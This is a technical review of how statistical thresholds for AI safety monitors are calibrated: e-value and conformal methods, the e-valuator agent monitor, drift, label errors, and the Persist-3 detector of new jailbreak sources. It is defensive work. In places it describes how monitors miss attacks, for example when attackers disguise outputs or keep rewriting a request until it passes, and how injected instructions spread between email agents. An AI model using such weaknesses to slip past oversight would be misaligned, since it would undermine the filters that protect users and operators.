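The simplest bound, Hoeffding's, is

U(t) = R(t) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

The simple Hoeffding bound, like Vovk's simpler formula, needs about 15,000 examples to support a 1% limit with δ at 5%. Bates and colleagues say an exact binomial bound should always be used when the loss is either zero or one. The exact bound allows four false alarms in 1,000 and gives the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm. Schirmer and colleagues used a compromise, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which allows three, so their monitor was slightly stricter than it had to be.

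### Adding up the evidence

A threshold on the highest score ignores the rest of the sequence, even though ten mildly suspicious scores in a row can be stronger evidence than a single high one. The likelihood ratio of the whole sequence so far takes all of them into account:

M_t = p₁(s₁, …, s_t) / p₀(s₁, …, s_t)

Here s₁ to s_t are the scores from the first t checks, p₁ is their probability if the output is unsafe, and p₀ is their probability if it is safe.

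This ratio is an e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis. An e-value is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the output is unsafe, at odds that would be fair if it were safe. If the output is safe, the gambler's expected wealth is at most $1, so the chance of having at least $100 after any given check is at most 1%. A higher chance would push the expected wealth above $1.

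The gambler could also decide to stop as soon as the wealth reached $100, but no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable. The chance of ever reaching $100 is therefore at most 1% too. This is Ville's inequality:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any check, given that the output is safe) ≤ α

With a 1% limit, the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100. The guarantee holds for any number of checks and needs no calibration set, as long as p₀ and p₁ are known.

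Suppose a monitor makes 20 independent checks on each output, with scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for safe outputs and at 1 for unsafe ones. To keep the chance of flagging a safe output at any of the 20 checks to 1%, a single score threshold must be 3.29, which detects only 20% of unsafe outputs. Flagging an output when the likelihood ratio accumulated over its checks reaches 100 detects about 92%.

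The single threshold does better than the ratio above if the harm is in one place. Suppose an unsafe output is harmless apart from one sentence halfway through, whose score is centred at 4. The single threshold detects 76% of such outputs. The ratio, which is designed for slightly raised scores throughout, detects fewer than 10%, because the harmless scores before that sentence have already pushed it well below one. A ratio designed for isolated harmful sentences would do better. Adding up evidence therefore helps only if the model of unsafe sequences is roughly right.

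Ville's inequality is also cautious. In the first example, the ratio reaches 100 on only about 0.5% of safe outputs, half of what the limit allows. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show where the rest goes. For a boundary b and a fixed number of checks, with all terms calculated for safe outputs,

1 = b × P(crossing) + overshoot + expected decline + remainder

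In the example, these terms are about 0.51, 0.41, 0 and 0.08. The overshoot is large because the ratio usually jumps well past 100. The decline is zero because the game is exactly fair. The remainder comes from outputs whose ratio hasn't crossed the boundary by the last check, and for a true likelihood ratio it equals the miss rate, here 8%. Lowering the boundary to about 53 would use the full 1% and raise detection to about 94%, but the limit would then hold for only 20 checks.

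### When the ratio is an estimate

In practice nobody knows p₀ and p₁. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, learn the ratio from labelled examples. Their method, also called e-valuator, monitors AI agents that solve problems in steps, while a verifier (a model that grades each step) supplies the scores. The aim is to flag runs that will end in a wrong answer. The method works as follows:

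1. Split the labelled runs into two parts.
2. For each step t, use the first part to train a classifier that takes all the scores up to t and estimates the probability g_t that the run will fail.
3. Convert this probability into an estimated likelihood ratio, where π is the share of runs that fail:

M_t = [ g_t / (1 − g_t) ] × [ (1 − π) / π ]

4. Record the highest ratio in each successful run from the second part, and use these values to set the threshold.

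If the estimated ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would supply the threshold and step 4 would be unnecessary. But an estimate can average more than one on successful runs, and the chance of reaching 100 may then exceed 1%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the ratio uses a model fitted to the same data that it is testing. This inflates the ratio by roughly the square root of the number of observations, or about 14 times after 200 observations. E-valuator avoids this bias by training on separate runs, but this doesn't guarantee that its estimated ratios average one on successful runs.

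Step 4 restores the limit by applying the umbrella algorithm's binomial calculation to the highest ratios. The calculation works for any sequence of numbers, so a bad estimate of the ratio lowers the detection rate without breaking the limit. The guarantee no longer depends on the theory of e-values. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea more generally. According to the paper, the method requires independent examples from the null hypothesis and a fixed monitoring period.

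It can also require a lot of data. Sadhuka and colleagues split the desired limit, calibrating to 90% of it and setting δ to the remaining 10%. For a 1% limit, setting the threshold alone takes at least 765 successful runs. Conformal risk control, which gives a weaker guarantee, can work with as few as 99.

### E-valuator's experiments

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on three mathematics and three question-answering datasets. Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, used tools such as search, and Claude Haiku 3.5 stated a probability of success after each action. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, and a model trained to grade reasoning scored its work. On most datasets, they calibrated e-valuator on 20% of the runs, tested it on the rest and repeated this for 50 random splits.

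E-valuator stayed within the false-alarm limit on all six datasets. A randomized version of Ville's threshold, applied to the same estimated ratios, exceeded the limit on four of them, probably because of estimation error. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a limit of 40%.

| Monitor | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Flag when the stated probability of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
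| Estimated ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Stated probability, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The first monitor fails because a probability of success below 40% doesn't mean a false-alarm rate below 40%, even when the probability is well calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and is right about both groups. Flagging every run rated below 1% would flag about half of all successful runs, because the low-rated group is so large.

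E-valuator appears to detect more than twice as many failures as the last monitor, which uses a single calibrated threshold, but much of this gap arises because the single threshold uses less than a third of the false alarms allowed. This is probably because stated probabilities tend to produce tied scores. The first and last rows apply different thresholds to the same scores, so they are roughly two points on one ROC curve. Interpolating between them suggests that a single threshold with 31% false alarms would detect about 55% to 60% of failures. At equal false-alarm rates, e-valuator's advantage would then still be substantial, but about 20 percentage points instead of 42.

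E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner. On the MATH dataset with a 30% limit, it took 5.5 steps on average, against at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Stopping flagged runs cut token use on MATH by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have done almost as well, saving about as many tokens and leaving accuracy at about 48%.

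### A single threshold on other scores

Schirmer and colleagues compared single thresholds with the calibrated version of e-valuator and an "anytime" version that uses Ville's threshold of 1/α. All the monitors had access to the same scores and calibration data. On MATH, a newer grading model scored solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B.

The anytime version of e-valuator exceeded the false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%. Every other monitor stayed within its limit. The anytime version also detected the most wrong solutions at strict limits, but that comparison is unfair to the monitors that stayed within them. The calibrated version detected about as many wrong solutions as the upper-confidence-bound threshold. Conformal risk control detected somewhat more than that threshold, as expected from its weaker guarantee. The single thresholds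 raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than either version of e-valuator.

The researchers then tested how well the monitors detect harmful text, using two datasets. Anthropic's red-teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. FineHarm contains single answers, and a small model trained on FineHarm scored them token by token. All the monitors stayed within their limits on both datasets, and the single thresholds again raised alarms earlier. The calibrated e-valuator detected the most on the red-teaming conversations, while the single thresholds detected the most on FineHarm.

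Detection depended heavily on the underlying scores. It was close to 100% on FineHarm, but no monitor reached 80% on the red-teaming conversations. Detection of Mistral's wrong solutions also fell sharply when Mistral's own token probabilities replaced the grading model's scores, as the first section described.

These results show that a simple threshold sometimes matches a more elaborate decision rule learned from data. They don't show whether hypothesis testing or machine learning is better, because each method uses both. The single threshold relies on a trained verifier or guard, e-valuator adds more classifiers on top of the same kind of score, and both control false alarms with statistical methods.

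### Why the two papers disagree

The last monitor in the HotpotQA table is almost the same as Schirmer and colleagues' upper-confidence-bound threshold, so both papers compare essentially the same two rules. Sadhuka and colleagues find that e-valuator detects at least as much as the other rule on every dataset, and usually more. The choice of problems can't fully explain the papers' disagreement, because both use MATH.

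The quality of the scores probably explains part of the difference in results. The verifiers in the e-valuator experiments had areas under the ROC curve between 0.59 and 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With scores that weak, combining several steps in a classifier can help a lot. The classifier can also learn that a score of 0.6 means something different at step two than at step ten, and it can break ties between coarse scores. When a single score is already strong evidence, as on FineHarm, combining steps helps less and the extra classifiers add estimation error. The red-teaming result fits this pattern, since Llama Guard's scores were weaker there and e-valuator did better.

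The papers also measure speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the unsafe outputs that a monitor catches, which can penalise a monitor for catching difficult cases late. Suppose one monitor catches 50 of 100 unsafe outputs, all at the halfway point. Another catches the same 50 at the same point, plus 30 more when they are 90% complete. The second monitor's average delay is 65% of an output instead of 50%, although it is never slower on any output. If missed outputs count as 100%, the averages become 75% for the first monitor and 72% for the second. Sadhuka and colleagues include missed runs in their token counts.

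This can't explain all of the difference in speed, because on FineHarm the single thresholds caught more unsafe outputs and still caught them earlier. E-valuator may need several scores before its ratio is high enough, whereas one bad score can trigger a single threshold.

The comparisons above use limits of 5% or more, and e-valuator's most detailed results are at 30% and 40%, so they give little evidence about stricter limits. At a 1% limit, a single threshold can flag only the most extreme scores, which gives a monitor that adds up evidence more room to improve on it. But the estimated ratio then has to be accurate for the rare safe outputs that look most suspicious, and a few hundred training examples contain very few of these. E-valuator's calculations take less than a minute on a laptop, so an operator with enough labelled sequences can try both rules on the same scores. A fair comparison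 would use their detection rates on fresh data at the same whole-output false-alarm rate.

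## Whether the limit holds when inputs change or labels are wrong

A filter that meets its limit on fresh test data can still break it a few months later. The guarantees in the earlier sections depend on future outputs resembling the calibration set and on annotators having labelled that set correctly. But users find new uses for a chatbot, developers update the model, attackers try new tricks, and annotators make mistakes.

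### Changes within each class

A detector's false-alarm and miss rates don't change if only the proportion of unsafe outputs changes. They change when the safe or unsafe outputs themselves change in character. The false-alarm rate depends only on how safe outputs score, and the miss rate depends only on how unsafe outputs score, so a change in the outputs can break the limit on one rate without affecting the other.

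The table shows this for the two bell curves from the earlier sections (safe scores centred at 0, unsafe scores at 2). A 1% limit on false alarms gives the threshold of 2.33, and a 5% limit on misses gives the threshold of 0.36.

| Change after calibration | False alarms at 2.33 | Detection at 2.33 | Misses at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 5% |
| Safe scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 37% | 5% |
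| Unsafe scores fall by 1 | 1% | 9% | 26% |

Safe outputs might score higher if a chatbot became popular with toxicologists, and unsafe outputs might score lower if attackers learned a new way to disguise them. In the last row, an operator who limited false alarms still meets that limit exactly, but the filter catches a quarter as many unsafe outputs as before. An attacker who keeps rewriting a request until it passes breaks the assumption altogether, because the filter's decisions then determine which unsafe outputs it receives.

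A recent test of DonkeyRail, a detector for AI agents that handle email, shows that a threshold can produce far more false alarms when the safe outputs change. DonkeyRail flags replies that copy heavily from emails the agent has read, since copying may mean that a malicious instruction is spreading between agents. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) chose a threshold that allowed at most three alarms on 192 harmless replies, and none of those replies were flagged. The requests were then reworded and the source emails put in new formats. On 192 new harmless replies from each model, the same threshold flagged 15 by GPT-6 Luna (8%) and 69 by GPT-6.1 Sol (36%). Half of the requests asked the agent to quote an email or reuse it as a template. Compared with a looser threshold, this one also cut detection of Luna's harmful replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

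The small calibration set may explain some of this failure. The 192 replies came from 24 request templates, and even a clean result on 24 independent cases supports a limit no lower than about 12%. Luna's 8% is below that, but Sol's 36% is far above it.

### How far a shift can push the false-alarm rate

The size of a change in safe outputs limits the damage it can do. The usual measure is the total variation distance ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one set of outputs. The outputs that a filter flags are one such set. If the filter flagged a share α of safe outputs before, it therefore flags at most ε more of them now, which gives the bound that Bista and colleagues state for conformal p-values:

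false-alarm rate ≤ α + ε

The bound rarely helps much when the limit is strict. In the second row of the table, ε is about 0.20, so the bound allows a false-alarm rate of 21%, but the actual rate is 3.4%. An operator with a 1% limit who wanted to promise a rate of at most 2% would have to show that ε is at most 0.01. It is much easier to measure the new false-alarm rate directly.

Bista and colleagues measured this with their email classifiers. They took legitimate emails from two public collections: Enron, which has only body text, and SpamAssassin, which includes full headers. They set a 1% limit using one collection and tested it on the other.

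| Classifier | Emails tested | False alarms, calibrated on the same collection | False alarms, calibrated on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SpamAssassin | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Enron | 0.1% | 1.7% |

BERT's false-alarm rate nearly doubled. GPT-4o's results follow from its coarse scores, which allow only two thresholds near the limit. The looser one seems to flag about 0.8% of SpamAssassin emails and 1.7% of Enron emails, so it meets the limit when the operator calibrates on SpamAssassin but not on Enron. Claude's rates didn't change, probably because with its 11 scores, the threshold is the same either way.

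These failures are mild given how different the collections are. A simple text classifier could nearly always identify an email's source, which suggests that the total variation distance between the texts is close to 1. At that distance, the bound allows almost any false-alarm rate. But the bound also holds if ε measures only the change in the scores, and the scores of legitimate emails evidently changed much less than their wording.

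The way operators collect calibration examples can also create a shift. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed-legitimate emails aren't a random sample, since some were cleared automatically and others were confirmed by analysts or customers. Suppose an operator calibrates only on safe outputs that the current filter has passed. That set lacks the highest-scoring safe outputs, so a new 1% limit flags another 1% of what remains. After nine recalibrations, the filter would flag nearly 10% of all safe outputs, even though each calibration would appear to meet the 1% limit.

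### Groups that an average hides

The mix of safe outputs matters because a filter can block some kinds far more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of Anthropic's filters, trained to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, they blocked an additional 3.4%, an increase about nine times as large.

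The gap was wider still on exam questions, where the filters flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions written by specialists. People doing advanced chemistry were therefore the most likely to get false alarms. Sharma and colleagues had chosen thresholds that kept false alarms below set limits on general conversations and on harmless prompts that sound harmful, but they set no limit for specialist chemistry. They also found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is the quality of the score.

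If a share w of safe outputs belongs to a group that the filter flags at rate f, and the filter flags the rest at rate a, then

overall false-alarm rate = (1 − w) × a + w × f

If a is 1% and f is 26%, the overall rate reaches 2% when the group makes up 4% of safe traffic. A service could therefore exceed its limit because more chemists started using it, even if the filter and what chemists ask stayed the same.

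False-alarm rates can also be compared by users' language, but differences in the test examples can easily distort the comparison. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, measured a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% on English ones, with overlapping margins of error. All the Ukrainian false alarms were harmless texts that differed from a harmful one by only a small edit. On English texts translated into Ukrainian, the rate was 0.8%, so the difficulty of the examples probably explains the difference better than language does.

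Equal false-alarm rates don't guarantee equal protection. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compares moderation systems in eleven languages on hate speech and on harmless texts that resemble it. A small Qwen3Guard model flagged 40–50% of the harmless texts in ten of the languages, a high but nearly uniform rate. Its ability to separate harmful from harmless texts varied much more and was weakest in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so speakers of those languages got less protection despite a similar rate of false alarms.

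An operator can set a separate limit for each group by calibrating within it, as Vovk did for men and women. Each group then needs at least 299 safe examples for a 1% limit with δ at 5%. If an operator has 20 groups and wants 95% confidence that all of them are within the limit, a Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 597 examples per group, or 11,940 in total. Collecting enough examples is hardest for small groups. *SITO* had 115 to 118 harmless English examples in each category of harm, and even where the service flagged none of them, the data were still consistent with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

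Separate limits also reduce detection where it may matter most. Suppose harmless chemistry answers score 1 on average instead of 0, while unsafe ones still score 2. A single threshold of 2.33 flags 9% of the harmless chemistry answers. Raising the threshold for chemistry to 3.33 lowers that to 1%, but it also lowers detection of unsafe chemistry answers from 37% to 9%. In a filter against chemical weapons, the lost detection matters more than the avoided false alarms, so an operator might reasonably accept more false alarms among chemists or offer verified chemists a different service.

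The cost rule doesn't limit the false-alarm rate for any group, so the rate can vary between groups. The rule relies on the guard's probabilities, which can be right on average but wrong within a group. If those probabilities are too high for all advanced chemistry, the cost rule will also cause too many refusals for chemists. Correcting them requires labelled examples from chemistry, including unsafe ones.

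### Unsafe examples in the safe calibration set

Even if nothing changes after calibration, the labels may be wrong. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) built a dataset from nine earlier ones and had three language models relabel 32,460 samples. The models disagreed about 38% of them, though sometimes only about the category of harm. People also disagree. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked 84 responses on which an automated judge and a human had disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Without seeing either verdict, they reversed the human label in 18 cases. The error rate across all the labels is probably much lower, because these responses were already disputed.

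Even a careful reader can't always tell from a transcript whether an action was allowed. Xiao constructed 64 pairs of agent transcripts with identical text, where an outside policy permitted the action in one and forbade it in the other. A guard or annotator with only the text to go on must get one of each pair wrong.

A few such errors can matter because a strict limit leaves so few examples above the threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, a 1% limit and δ at 5%, the umbrella algorithm allows four examples above the threshold. Suppose annotators labelled five unsafe outputs as safe, and all five score higher than the 995 safe ones. The algorithm then sets the threshold at the lowest of those five scores, so it doesn't flag outputs that score below that, even if they score higher than every safe example in the set.

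These labelling errors reduce detection more for a good guard than for a poor one. On the usual bell curves, many mislabelled outputs get middling scores that don't affect the threshold, so five of them lower average detection only from about 28% to 24%. With a better guard, whose unsafe scores are centred at 4, most of the five would get top scores and raise the threshold, and detection would fall from about 92% to 75%.

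The false-alarm limit survives all this. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound for conformal p-values. For a calibration set with n safe examples and m unsafe ones labelled safe,

false-alarm rate ≤ α − m/(n + 1) × (h − α)

where h is the expected share of the mislabelled examples that score above the threshold. Any reasonable guard gives unsafe outputs high scores, so h is larger than α and the true rate stays below the limit. Even if every mislabelled example scored low and h were zero, five of them among 995 safe ones could raise a 1% rate only to about 1.005%.

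The opposite mistake is more likely to break the limit. Suppose annotators wrongly label five borderline safe outputs as unsafe, and the operator drops them from the calibration set. If these were among the highest-scoring safe outputs, nine safe outputs actually score above the threshold instead of the four the algorithm allows. The average false-alarm rate doubles to 1%, and the chance of exceeding the limit rises from about 3% to 46%, the same as for the plain conformal method.

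When the limit is on misses, the most harmful labelling errors are safe outputs marked as unsafe in the calibration set. Schirmer and colleagues' rule allows four misses among 99 unsafe calibration examples at a 5% limit. If five of those 99 were safe outputs that annotators had mislabelled, even a guard that separated the classes perfectly would have to flag the highest-scoring of the five, and would therefore flag about one in six safe outputs.

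### Repairing the labels or correcting for them

One possible remedy is to delete the most suspicious examples from the safe calibration set. Bashari and colleagues tested this on six sets of images. The task was to spot pictures from a different collection, with a 1% limit on false alarms. The table gives their average results when 3% of the calibration set came from the other collection.

| Treatment of the reference set | False-alarm rate | Detection relative to no treatment |
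|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Delete the highest 3% of scores unseen | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Check the 50 highest scores, delete only the foreign pictures | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| Check 50 pictures at random and use only those | 0% | 0 |
| Delete every foreign picture (impossible in practice) | 1.0% | 1.55 |

Deleting examples without checking them also removes genuine ones with high scores, which breaks the limit. Fifty randomly chosen examples are too few to support a 1% limit. Checking the 50 highest-scoring examples took very little work and recovered nearly all the lost detection. The researchers' theorem covers only a small number of checks, about ten for a 1% limit and 1,000 examples, but in their tests on another dataset the error rate stayed within the limit with more checks.

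For a safety filter, someone would reread the 50 highest-scoring outputs in the calibration set without knowing their scores or original labels. A reviewer who expects unsafe outputs may delete borderline safe ones, which would bring back the problem in the second row.

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, offer a correction that needs no relabelling. It starts from two rates that the operator can observe: r₀, the share of examples labelled safe that a threshold would flag, and r₁, the share of examples labelled unsafe that it would flag. Let m₀ be the share of examples labelled safe that really are safe, and m₁ the share of examples labelled unsafe that are in fact safe. Then

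true false-alarm rate = r₀ − (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (r₁ − r₀)

The subtracted term is the part of the apparent false-alarm rate that comes from mislabeled unsafe outputs. Yao and colleagues estimate it on held-out examples and use the estimate to lower the threshold that the umbrella algorithm sets.

One of their examples uses the same two bell curves, with 15% of the labels wrong in each group and a 5% limit on false alarms. A threshold of 2.52 appears to flag 5% of safe outputs. The formula gives a true false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, because most of the apparent false alarms are unsafe outputs mislabeled as safe. At that threshold the filter catches 30% of unsafe outputs, compared with 64% at a true false-alarm rate of 5%.

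The correction needs the shares m₀ and m₁, which an operator with unreliable labels is unlikely to know. Yao and colleagues show that a cautious guess is enough, provided it doesn't overstate the number of wrong labels. In one simulation, 5% of the labels in each group were wrong, and the limit and the allowed probability of exceeding it were both 10%. The table gives results with 2,000 labelled examples per class, with the paper's two error types renamed as false alarms and misses.

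| Assumed share of wrong labels | Chance of breaking the false-alarm limit | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0% | 27% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 5% (correct) | 9% | 20% |
| 7% | 46% | 17% |

Overestimating the label error rates by two percentage points broke the limit 14% of the time with 200 examples per class, and almost half the time with more data. An unbiased estimate isn't safe either, because it will often be too high. In a test on 4,601 emails with deliberately altered labels, the correction kept false alarms under control and missed less spam than the ordinary umbrella algorithm.

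The formula also assumes that annotators are equally likely to mislabel any output of a given class. In practice, they probably make most of their mistakes on borderline outputs, whose scores lie closer to the threshold. Rereading the highest-scoring examples doesn't depend on that assumption, so it seems the better choice if an operator can get a reliable reader for an afternoon.

### Testing for a new kind of attack

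Correct labels don't help with attacks that nobody has seen yet. A new attack method may lower the detection rate for weeks before anyone notices, because the false-alarm rate doesn't reveal the drop. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use a hypothesis test to detect the change in attacks directly. Their detector, Persist-3, tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a known source, meaning a known attack method used against a particular model.

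The null hypothesis is that the current prompts come from one of the known sources, and the alternative is that they come from none of them. Persist-3 works as follows:

1. For each prompt, it takes the target model's internal activity and measures how far this lies from the typical activity for each known source.
2. It converts each distance into a conformal p-value, by comparing it with the distances of held-out prompts from that source.
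3. For each source, it averages −log p over the last ten prompts, so that a higher average means stronger evidence against that source.
4. It takes the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the source that best explains the recent prompts.
5. It raises an alarm when this lowest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Taking the lowest average matters because prompts from one known source will look foreign to all the others, so an alarm triggered by rejecting any single source would go off constantly. Because the window is short, earlier prompts stop affecting the decision after 12 new ones, though a window that includes prompts from two known sources can still cause a false alarm.

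Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four small models, and treated each method in turn as the unknown one. The attack changed halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. They set the threshold on streams from known sources, allowing false alarms in at most 1% of streams with a single source and 5% of those that switched between known sources. Persist-3 detected the new method in 45.8% of streams. Another detector, SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of the 1,835 single-source streams.

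Persist-3 thus missed more than half of the new methods even with 500 prompts. Its success depended almost entirely on how far the new method was from the nearest known one (a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven methods). Its short memory is an advantage if attackers switch methods often, but SR-DKW looks like the better detector here.

The researchers then added both monitors to existing guards. In a replay of recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, once a monitor raised an alarm, it sent every later prompt to stricter review. The table counts attacks that had originally succeeded, on the assumption that the review stops them.

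| Guard | Blocked by the guard alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

Each additional 100 prompts sent to review stopped five to eight more attacks, a modest gain. It would be harder to achieve in an ordinary service, because the test streams contained only attacks. Harmless prompts, such as a question about gardening, don't come from any known attack source either, so an operator would first have to separate out the attacking accounts.

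Persist-3 is the kind of hypothesis test Li and Tong recommend, since it uses many prompts to answer one question. An alarm means the guard's measured detection rate may no longer apply, but it does not show what the new rate is.

### The cost of fresh labels

Minimising expected cost does not protect against any of these changes, because its probabilities come from a classifier trained on old examples, and a classifier can rely on a pattern that later disappears. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this problem in their guard for chatbot answers. In their first training set, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well by classifying the user's prompt and ignoring the answer. When tested on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Changing the threshold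 or cost ratio could not have fixed this. A second round of training on 106,043 purpose-built answers raised the guard's average F1 from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38% of its false alarms.

Retraining also invalidates the old threshold, because the new guard gives different scores. Bista and colleagues advise operators to freeze the updated model, collect fresh legitimate examples and calibrate again before using it. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 examples and having people review everything until then. With 100 examples and a 1% limit, BERT's false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% but varied by about 0.6 points between calibration sets. With 1,000, the variation fell to 0.2 points.

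Renewing a false-alarm limit takes much less labeling than anything that requires unsafe examples. If one output in a thousand is unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains about one unsafe output, and rereading the 50 outputs with the highest scores will probably find it. An operator could do that every week. Renewing a limit on misses, retraining the guard or correcting its probabilities requires examples of the new unsafe outputs, which are rare in ordinary traffic and which the current filter may miss.
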